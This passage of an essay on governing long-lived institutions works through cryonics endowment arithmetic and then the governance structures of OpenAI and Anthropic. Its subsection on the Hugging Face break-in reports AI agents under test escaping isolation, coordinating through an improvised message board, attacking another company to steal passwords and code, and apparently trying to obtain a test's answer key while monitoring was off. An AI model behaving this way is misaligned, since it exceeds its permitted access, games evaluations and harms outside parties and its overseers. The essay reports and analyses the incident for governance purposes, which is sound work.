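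| Real return | Costs rise with inflation | Costs rise 0.5% a year faster | Costs rise 1% a year faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $33,333 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| 2% | $50,000 | $66,667 | $100,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $200,000 | No sum is enough |

Wages have usually risen faster than prices over long periods, so the right-hand columns are not especially pessimistic for an institution that mostly pays staff.

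A founder who gets one of these numbers slightly wrong may never find out. Suppose a fund of $50,000 pays out $1,000 a year in constant prices but earns 1% a year after inflation instead of 2%. It will run out after about 70 years. After 20 years it will have lost 22% of its real value, but with inflation at 2.5% its balance will be almost $64,000, so trustees who looked only at the balance would think the fund was growing.

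Early prices suggest that cryonics organisations made this sort of mistake. *Cryonics* (1981) lists the yearly storage charges of Trans Time, a Californian company, as $2,600 for a body and $900 for a head. Alcor's *The Cost of Cryonics* (1990) reports that in 1982 Alcor budgeted lump sums for the same care of $80,000 for a body and $15,000 for a head. To cover Trans Time's charges forever, those sums would have had to earn 3.25% and 6% a year after inflation. At a 2% return, Alcor would have needed $130,000 and $45,000. Alcor's own costs may have been lower than Trans Time's charges, but it also left its prices unchanged until 1990, while consumer prices in the United States rose by about a third.

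Alcor has since built up much more capital. *A Mathematical Model of Alcor's Economic Survival* puts the trust at $17.3 million in 2022, or just under $70,000 for each of Alcor's 248 patients. Spending 3% of the trust each year would provide $2,095 per patient. A more cautious 2% would provide about $1,400, and 1% about $700. These are averages, and storing a body costs more than storing a head.

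Alcor's accounts put its reserve for the care of existing patients at $6.8 million (Alcor 2013) and later at $13.5 million (Alcor 2021). The trust's investment account was 22% larger than this reserve at the end of 2013 and 40% larger at the end of 2021. The account then shrank by 13% in 2022, from $18.9 million to $16.4 million, while US prices rose by more than 6%. A newsletter written after the end of 2025, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Reinvigorated Alcor and Growth in Cryonics*, calls the trust "very healthy".

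Alcor's published returns are not a safe guide to how much the trust can spend. Alcor reports total returns of 12.17% for 2014 and 14.7% for 2016, and both figures exactly match the growth in the account's balance over the year. Unless no money moved in or out, they mix investment gains with deposits and withdrawals. The operating agreement sets a better test by allowing transfers to the research reserve only if care has cost less than 2% of the assets in each of the last three years. The capital must therefore be more than 50 times the yearly cost.

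The Cryonics Institute is far cheaper. It charges lifetime members $28,000 and annual members $35,000, according to SevenPonds' *Alternatives To Burial* (2025). Even if the institute spent none of the lower fee on freezing, a 2% return would provide $560 a year per person. For the 264 people it stored in December 2024 (278 by 2026), that comes to about $148,000 a year for nitrogen, buildings and staff. A frugal organisation that also collects dues and donations might manage on that, but it would have little room for costs to grow.

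Liquid nitrogen is a small part of the cost of long-term storage, since Alcor put the bulk price at 10 to 20 cents a litre in 2017. *The Allocation of Long Term Care Costs at Alcor* also lists rent, utilities, staff and the replacement of storage vessels. Alcor pools its patients' money, so a patient who paid too little in the 1980s is as safe as one who paid more recently. But if Alcor charges too little for a decade, there is less money for every patient's care.

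A foundation that makes grants can reduce them after a bad year in the markets, but a vessel holding cryonics patients needs the same amount of nitrogen every year. Cryonics organisations can cut back in one way, by keeping only the patient's head. Perry reports that this has saved several patients whose funding ran out, and that none of the early failures involved a patient stored this way. In 1983 relatives of a man in California turned down an offer to keep his head frozen free of charge, and had him thawed and buried. A founder could avoid such a dispute by specifying in advance which part of a service the custodian must continue if it cannot afford the whole.

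### Who controls the custodian

Critics within cryonics blame Alcor's self-perpetuating board for poor management and a lack of professional medical staff, and members cannot vote to replace it. The Patient Care Trust only partly solves this, because Alcor's directors also elect its trustees. Defenders can reply that nobody can take over the board by joining Alcor, and that directors who expect to be stored there have good reason to look after the patients.

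At the Cryonics Institute, voting members elect four directors each year for three-year terms. To vote, members must have full funding for their own preservation and must either be lifetime members or have paid yearly dues for at least three years. These elections do change the board. In 2024 Lauren Fosco won a seat with 110 votes, and Paul Hagen, a director for many years, lost his with 62.

Few people vote, however. The six candidates received 524 votes in total, so if each voter could choose four, as few as 131 people may have taken part. No candidate received more than 112 votes, so 113 newcomers who all voted for the same four people could have won all four seats. A second such victory would have given them eight of the twelve directors. Lifetime membership for 113 people costs about $141,000, and they could meet the funding requirement fairly cheaply through insurance. Control would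 be valuable because the institute's members own its assets and can change most of its bylaws. More existing members would probably vote if someone warned them.

Living members have much the same interests as the frozen patients, since they expect to become patients themselves, but they also benefit from low fees now. Neither kind of board has a long enough record to show which looks after patients better. A sensible compromise would leave Alcor's board in place but let a modest number of funded members demand an independent inspection of the storage vessels and the accounts. This would let members expose neglect without giving a hostile group control.

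Valeria Udalova and Danila Medvedev, a former couple who had run the Russian cryonics company KrioRus together, each claimed the right to manage it. According to news reports, in September 2021 Udalova and a group of helpers loaded vessels containing frozen bodies onto lorries at the storage site near Moscow before police stopped them. An endowment would not have prevented this, because the dispute was about control rather than unpaid bills. The patients needed an agreed rule about who could move them and somebody outside the dispute to enforce it.

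### Preparing for the custodian to fail

At Chatsworth, one man held the patients, collected the money and had nearly all the information about their condition. A founder should split control of the three. Alcor's trusts hold the money apart from the operating organisation, although according to the newsletter quoted by Fight Aging!, the operating side "has historically struggled to keep pace". Alcor now wants a second endowment, for operations, which it needs because a rich trust cannot care for patients if the organisation that employs the staff collapses.

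The organisation also has to retain its staff's knowledge after they leave or die. Perry, who looked after Alcor's patients and wrote their history, died in April 2026 after a vehicle struck him. He had been with Alcor for 37 years, according to Cryonics Society's *FutureNews* (2026). Alcor happened to be training more than thirty medical and emergency workers that week, and it preserved him. Training others before an experienced person leaves costs money every year, so a founder should include that cost in c.

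The information to preserve includes proof of what people agreed to. In 1990 Alcor froze a woman who turned out to have left a will saying she did not want this. Her husband argued that she had revoked the will, which survived only as a photocopy, but the courts disagreed, and she was buried in 1994. This was the right result if the will reflected her wishes, but better records could have settled the question before Alcor froze her.

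The choice of equipment affects how long patients would stay preserved if they were neglected. Liquid nitrogen storage needs no pumps or power supply, only regular refilling. In August 2026 a Swiss foundation received a vessel designed to hold whole bodies at about −140°C, a temperature that should cause fewer cracks in the tissue. It is still being tested. The Cryonics Society notes that the vessel depends on sensors and electrical controls, holds less nitrogen and may need refilling more often. Better preservation could therefore leave less time to rescue the patients if the staff stopped turning up.

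That time matters because patients must be moved before the nitrogen runs out, and DeBlasio's capsule had almost none left after seven weeks. Alcor's contract lets members name people or organisations that might help move them or take over their care. The Patient Care Trust binds any successor to Alcor that holds its patients, and if Alcor disappears, the trustees can ask a court to make the trust independent. But the trustees don't control the bodies, because Alcor decides where to keep them. *The Venturist Cryonics Trust Agreement* lets trustees look for a new custodian as soon as they judge that the current one is in serious difficulty. This is better than waiting for it to close, but the trustees must then find a custodian that is suitable and willing. A founder could arrange the transfer in advance with a second organisation, set aside money for it and have both organisations practise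 it.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer that promises to keep an independent team testing its models for dangerous abilities. If a team of ten costs $5 million a year, it needs an endowment of $250 million at a 2% real return, or $500 million if its costs rise 1% a year faster than prices. The cost of computing for the tests could grow much faster than any safe investment, and then no endowment would cover it. The founder could endow the salaries and records, and have the company promise in an enforceable contract to pay for the computing. The contract should also name an outside tester who regularly receives copies of the methods and results, and who has the right to take over, with access to the models, if the company disbands the team.

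## Judging OpenAI's arrangement

The charity that controls OpenAI could easily afford such a team. Its stake in the company is worth roughly $190 billion, which at a 2% real return would endow 760 teams of ten. But in September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI, found no public evidence that the charity had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

### A charity that needed billions

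OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general defending OpenAI's plans, says the founders thought a public charity would serve this mission best and expected donations to pay for it.

Donations could not keep up with the cost of computing. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 two years earlier. By 2018 the board feared that richer companies with no charitable purpose would overtake OpenAI. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns, with the first investors able to make up to 100 times what they put in. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors that its duty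 to the mission came before profit.

The caps let OpenAI raise money without signing away the enormous profits that AGI might bring. They cost investors nothing until such profits looked likely, so they were easy to keep in the early years, as was Google's pledge to DeepMind.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts that employees revolted, investors put heavy pressure on the board, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

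An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety, so the board was not trying to stop a dangerous product. But the episode does show that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use when nearly all the staff side with him, because a charter cannot stop employees from resigning together, even though it can stop investors from buying control of the board.

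The charities and labour leaders who petitioned California's attorney general said the employees were protecting the value of their stakes. OpenAI called this claim "outrageous" and said there was "zero support" for it. Whatever the employees' motive, the board could not run OpenAI without them. OpenAI argues that the episode left the nonprofit stronger, because it added five independent directors within months, tightened its policy on conflicts of interest and opened a whistleblower hotline. These changes might help a board avoid bad decisions, but they would not help it carry out a decision that employees opposed.

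### Keeping control and giving up the caps

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a PBC that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would receive shares and use them to fund charitable projects. OpenAI's reason was again that it needed capital. It told California that many potential investors had stayed away because it could not offer ordinary shares, and that those who did invest had insisted that it restructure soon. The Barnes gallery's rescuers had set a similar condition.

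This time, public officials questioned the plan. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI presents this as the board's own decision, made after "serious deliberation" and talks with both offices. Jennings's press release, republished by WGMD as *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

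When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received 26% of the company, compared with the roughly 10–20% first proposed, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts Microsoft's share at about 27% and the share held by employees and other investors at 47%. The Foundation will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

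In exchange, the Foundation gave up the caps. A simplified example shows what they could have been worth. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion and could earn at most 100 times that, or $1 trillion, with everything else going to the nonprofit:

| Total value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
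| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The two arrangements give the nonprofit the same amount at about $1.35 trillion. The real caps varied between investors, and the example leaves out the nonprofit's other rights under both structures. Even so, the exchange gave the Foundation more if OpenAI became an ordinary success and much less if it became the richest company in history, the outcome the caps were designed for.

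In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) complain that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received fair value. Outsiders did examine the terms. Jennings's office hired its own financial adviser, Moelis, and OpenAI says independent advisers also assisted the Foundation's board. But this is not the same as a public appraisal that critics could check.

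### The Foundation's powers

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N, and not through its 26% stake, although Fortune (2026) described it as having "ceded 74% control". According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell itself or issue other shares that carry votes on directors.

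On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission and ignore stockholders' financial interests, which a PBC's directors must normally weigh. This is far stricter than the ordinary duty, but Aguilar and Bracy point out that the company's articles do not define "safety and security". Delaying a model because it might help hackers would clearly count, but deciding how much computing power to give safety researchers might not. Directors who wanted to consider profits would have a reason to read the words narrowly.

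The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers.

The memorandum also calls for a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over safety decisions. Stokel-Walker describes a weaker arrangement, in which Altman or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough under the company's Preparedness Framework and the committee can intervene. If a release needs the committee's approval, inaction blocks it, but if the committee can only intervene, inaction lets it go ahead. Jefferson drew the same distinction between laws that expire and laws that must be repealed. OpenAI has not published the contract,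 so outsiders cannot tell which power the committee has.

| Term | Who can act on a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors | The Foundation and the attorneys general | The Foundation's board may give up its Class N shares |
| Only the mission counts on safety and security | The Foundation, by replacing directors, and the attorneys general | Most of the Foundation's directors would be judging themselves |
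| The committee can halt a release | The committee and the attorneys general | The committee depends on the company for information |
| The attorney general gets 21 days' notice of a change of control or mission | The attorney general | Notice is not a veto |
| The company gives the Foundation staff and resources free of charge | The Foundation, whose view prevails in a dispute | The Foundation has to ask |
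| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | The attorneys general | The memorandum doesn't specify what the report must cover |

California can take a dispute over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco. OpenAI's commitments to Delaware accompany the state attorney general's statement that she would not object to the restructuring. She represents the beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Members of the public are not parties to either agreement.

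Some of the details are well designed. The 21 days do not start until California has received all the important facts, and the Foundation must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to examine the change. This spares the attorney general the shortage of money that hampered the Barnes students. But to stop a change, the attorney general still has to persuade a court within a few weeks. The memorandum can end only if both sides agree in writing, so its survival depends on the determination of future attorneys general, who are elected.

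### Two delays and nine shared directors

Kolter gave the best evidence that the committee does more than approve the company's plans when he testified in May 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed, for how long or at what cost, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee would hold up a release worth billions of dollars.

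Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says shared directors help the mission and commercial success advance together and avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings know more about it, and two hostile boards could give its staff conflicting orders. But the Foundation's main power is to replace the company's directors, and nine of the eleven people who hold that power would be voting on themselves or their colleagues.

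Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, all of whom sit on both boards. Two directors who joined in July 2026 run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that buy OpenAI's services. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners issued a year after the restructuring, Altman also has more than $2 billion in personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. On this count, at most five directors have no such tie, one short of a majority. A tie does not prove that a director will vote badly, but Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The memorandum lets the company's board decide which of its own members are independent.

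The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This is a strange division of labour if the Foundation's committee is supposed to overrule the company on safety. The memorandum lets the Foundation decide what it reasonably needs if the two disagree, so if the committee has no analysts of its own, the most likely reason is that the Foundation has not insisted on them.

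### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain pieces together the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. In May staff noticed some of them communicating through an improvised message board but did not realise what this meant. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

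The agents then found another way onto the internet. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in contact with each other joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they stole passwords and copied private code. They carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The software that monitors models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

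In a letter from several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) told OpenAI that the intrusion was an attempt to steal an answer key and cheat on a safety test. METR, an outside evaluator that investigated the intrusion, concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Neither explanation is reassuring about the company's controls.

The committee is best known for its power to halt a release, but that power could not have prevented this incident, because the agents did their damage during testing. The committee's authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded better isolation in May or June if it had known about the problem. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee. If nobody did, OpenAI needs a rule that staff must report certain events to the committee within a day, such as an agent reaching the internet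 without permission. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, it needs different members or better advice.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence of its conduct since then. It called the attack a "warning shot", published a technical report and paused much of the work on its next model until it could meet a higher security standard. It also gave the committee oversight of the investigation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their models got into other organisations' systems, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious. But most of OpenAI's steps were voluntary, and a later management could reverse them. Critics can also fairly point out that OpenAI had several warnings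 before the attack.

### Two deadlines

Both attorneys general required OpenAI to add, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI named Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. He had led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests until 2021 and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined the safety committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

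The two states worded the requirement differently. Delaware wanted at least two directors who served only on the Foundation's board, and this was met. California's memorandum says that "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides Kolter would do so, but Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it. If an existing director had left the company's board instead, eight people would sit on both boards rather than nine. Appointing Christiano still seems to serve the clause's purpose better than a transfer would have, because the Foundation gained an expert who was not already on the company's board.

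Christiano is also unusually willing to criticise the industry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Two such directors can ask awkward questions, but they need the support of four of the other nine directors to win a vote.

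The company also owes the public a yearly report on progress towards its mission, and the first was due by about the end of October. Not For Private Gain found none in early September, several weeks before the deadline, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. The campaign wanted the report to explain how the company defines "safety and security", what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack and how many people work for it. These would be good headings for any overseer's annual report, because readers could compare the answers from year to year.

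### Musk, California and other enforcers

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued it in 2024 for breach of charitable trust, among other claims. The verdict went against him in May 2026. That verdict does not settle whether OpenAI has kept its promises, because a court can reject a private claim about a charity if the plaintiff waited too long or had no right to sue. The California memorandum expressly leaves other people's lawsuits unaffected, and the trial did not change OpenAI's duties to the attorneys general.

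Musk's lawsuit was still useful to people with no stake in it, because the trial produced the testimony of Kolter and Taylor and much of the evidence about Altman's investments. OpenAI is right that Musk stood to profit from its difficulties. But unlike a rival with a grudge, a disinterested member of the public usually can't afford years of litigation. A founder who doesn't want to rely on such lawsuits for disclosure could require the overseer to publish its formal requests and the company's replies.

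California is the more important enforcer. By July 2026, according to Aguilar and Bracy, the attorney general's office had confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, and in September it said it was looking into the Hugging Face attack. California sued on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state accuses OpenAI of endangering the public and calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. These claims have not been proven, but the suit shows that California is still willing to take OpenAI to court after signing an agreement with it. There was a real danger that a year of negotiation would make the state reluctant to do so.

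The *OpenAI Report Card* records that in October the Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards. All of this came after the attack. An official who meets senior staff four times a year, as California's memorandum allows, can ask about last quarter's problems but is unlikely to notice an experiment going wrong this week.

### What a stock market listing could change

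In August 2026 OpenAI's finance chief told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. New investors could buy ordinary shares, but only the Class N shares appoint directors. Aguilar and Bracy note that the Foundation could sell its whole financial stake and still choose the board, unlike a foundation that relies on high-vote shares, such as Novo Nordisk's.

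The OpenAI Foundation's stake is already shrinking. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a total value of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%. Further sales of shares would reduce it again, but the Foundation would not lose any seats on the company's board.

The greater danger is that the Foundation's board will give up some of its rights to make the shares easier to sell. Investors might pay more for a company whose directors could never put safety before profit, and nine Foundation directors also have a duty to the company. The board would have to notify California at least 21 days before agreeing to weaken the Class N shares, but it would not need the state's consent. The Reuters trustees gave way when they faced a similar choice over Thomson's offer.

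A listing would also reduce the value of OpenAI shares that stockholders need to hold to sue over the balance between mission and profit, from about $17 billion to $2 million. Most new plaintiffs would probably complain that the directors had neglected profits, and they could not use that complaint against a genuine safety decision. But a charity or a group of worried employees could also afford a $2 million stake and sue to defend the mission. The MPower ruling would make such a suit hard to win, unless the directors' commercial ties counted as a personal conflict of interest.

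The Foundation would gain from being able to sell shares easily. At present, if the safety committee halted an important release and the company lost a tenth of its value, the Foundation would lose about $19 billion, or 19 times the minimum it planned in March to spend over the next year. The directors must not let this influence a safety decision, but they would find it easier to comply if the Foundation's wealth did not depend on what they decided. Unlike Hershey's trustees, the Foundation can diversify without giving up control.

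### The five choices

OpenAI's written terms combine a vague purpose with one excellent rule. Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity, and a board could defend almost any strategy in those words. Fortune found that OpenAI had reworded its mission six times across nine tax filings and had removed every mention of safety from the latest. The attorneys general limited this problem by tying the company to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the restructuring did not change. The rule that directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety questions is much more useful, because it bars them from weighing the other interests that might tempt them. It badly needs a public definition of a safety question and a list of decisions that always count as one.

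Changing the terms involves two boards and an attorney general, which makes it harder than changing a company policy. But it is easier than it looks, because nine people sit on both boards and the attorney general can only object. A founder copying the arrangement should require a court or some other independent body to approve any surrender of the Class N shares. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, though still contrary to the charitable mission. That judgement seems fair about control, but the loss of the caps is harder to defend on the founders' own reasoning.

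The Foundation's control is very strong against investors. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* claims "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry", and few companies have given a charity such complete power over the choice of directors. But in 2023 the threat came from the staff and the chief executive, backed by investors, and nothing in the new structure would help the board survive a similar revolt. The board would be in a better position if it had a plan for running the company without its chief executive and had agreed in advance with senior staff and major investors on how it would explain a safety decision to them.

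Succession is the weakest part of the arrangement. The Foundation's board chooses its own members, and most of those it has chosen also serve the company. This adds a standing conflict of interest to the usual risk that such a board drifts from its purpose. Christiano's appointment is a good start, but the Foundation needs a majority of directors who serve nowhere else in OpenAI, and it would be safer still if an outside body appointed a few of them.

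Funding is the easiest problem to fix. The Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, or about half a percent of its assets. For a quarter of that, it could endow a permanent team of ten to work for the safety committee, with its own lawyers and its own access to the company's test results, which the Foundation already has the right to demand.

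## Judging Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with no parent charity. Its charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly and for the long-term benefit of humanity. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders who choose some of its directors. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it gave its founders a majority of the ordinary votes and its employees a say in who fills one board seat.

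### A trust without beneficiaries

The trust's designers wanted to fix a weakness in the PBC form. Directors of a PBC may put the mission ahead of profit, but the stockholders who elect them mostly want profit. The designers therefore changed who elects the directors, as they explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Anthropic gave the trust a special class of shares, Class T, and the number of directors these shares could elect rose in stages. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026.

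The trust has five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company wanted directors to have the right incentives when its decisions might "reach far beyond Anthropic". Anthropic did not intend the trustees to take part in ordinary commercial decisions.

The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware common law and has no beneficiaries to enforce it, so the trust agreement gives the right of enforcement to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. These enforcers are also the people the trustees are supposed to restrain. They have good reason to sue trustees who harm the business, but little reason to sue trustees who stop caring about the mission and are too easy on the company.

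Because the trust was an experiment, its designers also let a very large majority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. By then, Anthropic would know more about how well the trust worked, and mistakes about AI would matter more.

This override worried critics because Anthropic did not say how large the majority had to be. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. The same critic later got the charter from the State of Delaware. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, stockholders could change the trust with 85% of the general votes, or with separate majorities of several groups of stockholders. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* records that 75% had been enough until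 November 2025.

An 85% threshold is high enough that a few impatient investors could not remove the trustees. But the critic called the charter only "a small positive update", because the trust agreement was still secret. A voting agreement was also secret, and the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that it might oblige the trustees to choose particular directors.

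### Five classes of shares

Anthropic (2026) reports that it sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, in a sale that closed on 20 November. A private sale to seven technology companies brought the total raised to nearly $120 billion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, only one of which the public can buy.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits | When it ends |
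|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, at one vote per share | Yes | No set end |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No | When fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No | No set end |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No | No set end |
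| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

The general vote covers most of what stockholders decide, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Without Class F, the founders would have held a small minority of those votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned about 2% of the company. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, so they at least had a chance to refuse.

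New sales of Class A shares cannot reduce the founders' 50.1%. They would keep it even if they gave away 98% of their shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic's stock, but their Class N shares give them no say in choosing directors.

### Who can end the trust

The charter in force in October 2026 had no clause that let stockholders override the trust. It allowed Class T to become ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent. Loops concluded that any override had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article on the listing, reports that the trust will last until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until the trust decides to withdraw and the board approves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic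 Files Its S-1*, instead interprets the arrangement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

These accounts are compatible. Founders and employees cannot end the trust by themselves, but they may be able to overrule it by stopping it from controlling the board, as the third scenario below shows.

The 85% vote is probably much harder to win now that Anthropic is a listed company, because many small investors in listed companies never vote. The old charter required 85% of all outstanding voting shares, not 85% of the votes cast. If the current rule does the same, and the holders of 10% of the shares don't vote, then the holders of about 94% of the remaining shares must vote in favour. If the holders of more than 15% don't vote, nobody can end the trust this way, even if every vote cast is in favour.

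The founders might also be able to block it. They own about 240 million Class A shares each, or nearly 1.7 billion in all. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, so there are roughly 17 billion shares in total. At least a third of those are Class N, so the founders hold around 15% of Class A, which is nearly enough for a veto. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would cut that to about 3%. But giving shares away does not always mean giving up the votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

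Fried and Reiter praised the override because the threat of removal might keep guardians reasonable, but a threat that investors can almost never carry out will have little effect.

The trust may be able to end itself far more easily. The trustees choose most of the directors whose approval they would need, so they could give up their power without asking investors or a court. The Reuters trustees had the same freedom when they accepted Thomson's offer. OpenAI's foundation must at least warn California's attorney general 21 days before it weakens its control, and Anthropic has announced no comparable agreement.

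KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, quotes Anthropic's reason for planning for the end of Class T, which is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The aim is sensible, because the trust might work badly or a public regulator might make it unnecessary. But the trustees should have to persuade somebody they did not appoint that circumstances have changed.

### If the founders disagree

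The seven members of the company that holds the Class F share are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. An eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not a member (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

If four of the seven founders agree, they cast the whole 50.1% and win even if every Class A share votes against them. If no majority of the founders agrees, their share splits in the same proportions as the Class A vote, so ordinary investors decide the outcome. Suppose three founders support a new director, three oppose and one abstains, while Class A holders vote 60% to 40% in favour. The founders' votes then also split 60% to 40%, and the director wins with 60% of the total.

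Investors would gain less from this than it seems. They could fill three seats, but the trust would still fill four. They also could not sell the company over the board's objection, because Delaware law requires both directors and stockholders to approve a merger.

Seven founders cannot tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains, but if one leaves, the remaining six can split evenly. A founder who wants to copy this rule at another company should specify how to fill a vacancy, or accept that a single departure could give investors the deciding vote.

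### If most of the founders leave

Class F lasts until fewer than three founders remain. If each founder independently has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, Class F has an even chance of ending by year 20. 凤凰网 reports that the founders can also choose to end their control ten years after the listing.

Before the share ends, it may give a great deal of power to very few people. Controlling it takes four founders when there are seven, but only two when three remain. If those three included both Amodei siblings, the siblings could cast 50.1% of the general vote on their own, however little stock they owned. It would be safer to reduce the share's voting power as founders left, or to end it once fewer than five remained.

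Once Class F is gone, Class A holders elect three directors and the trust keeps its four seats. The board divides into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms. Investors would have more influence than before but not control, and the trustees would be the most powerful people in the arrangement. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

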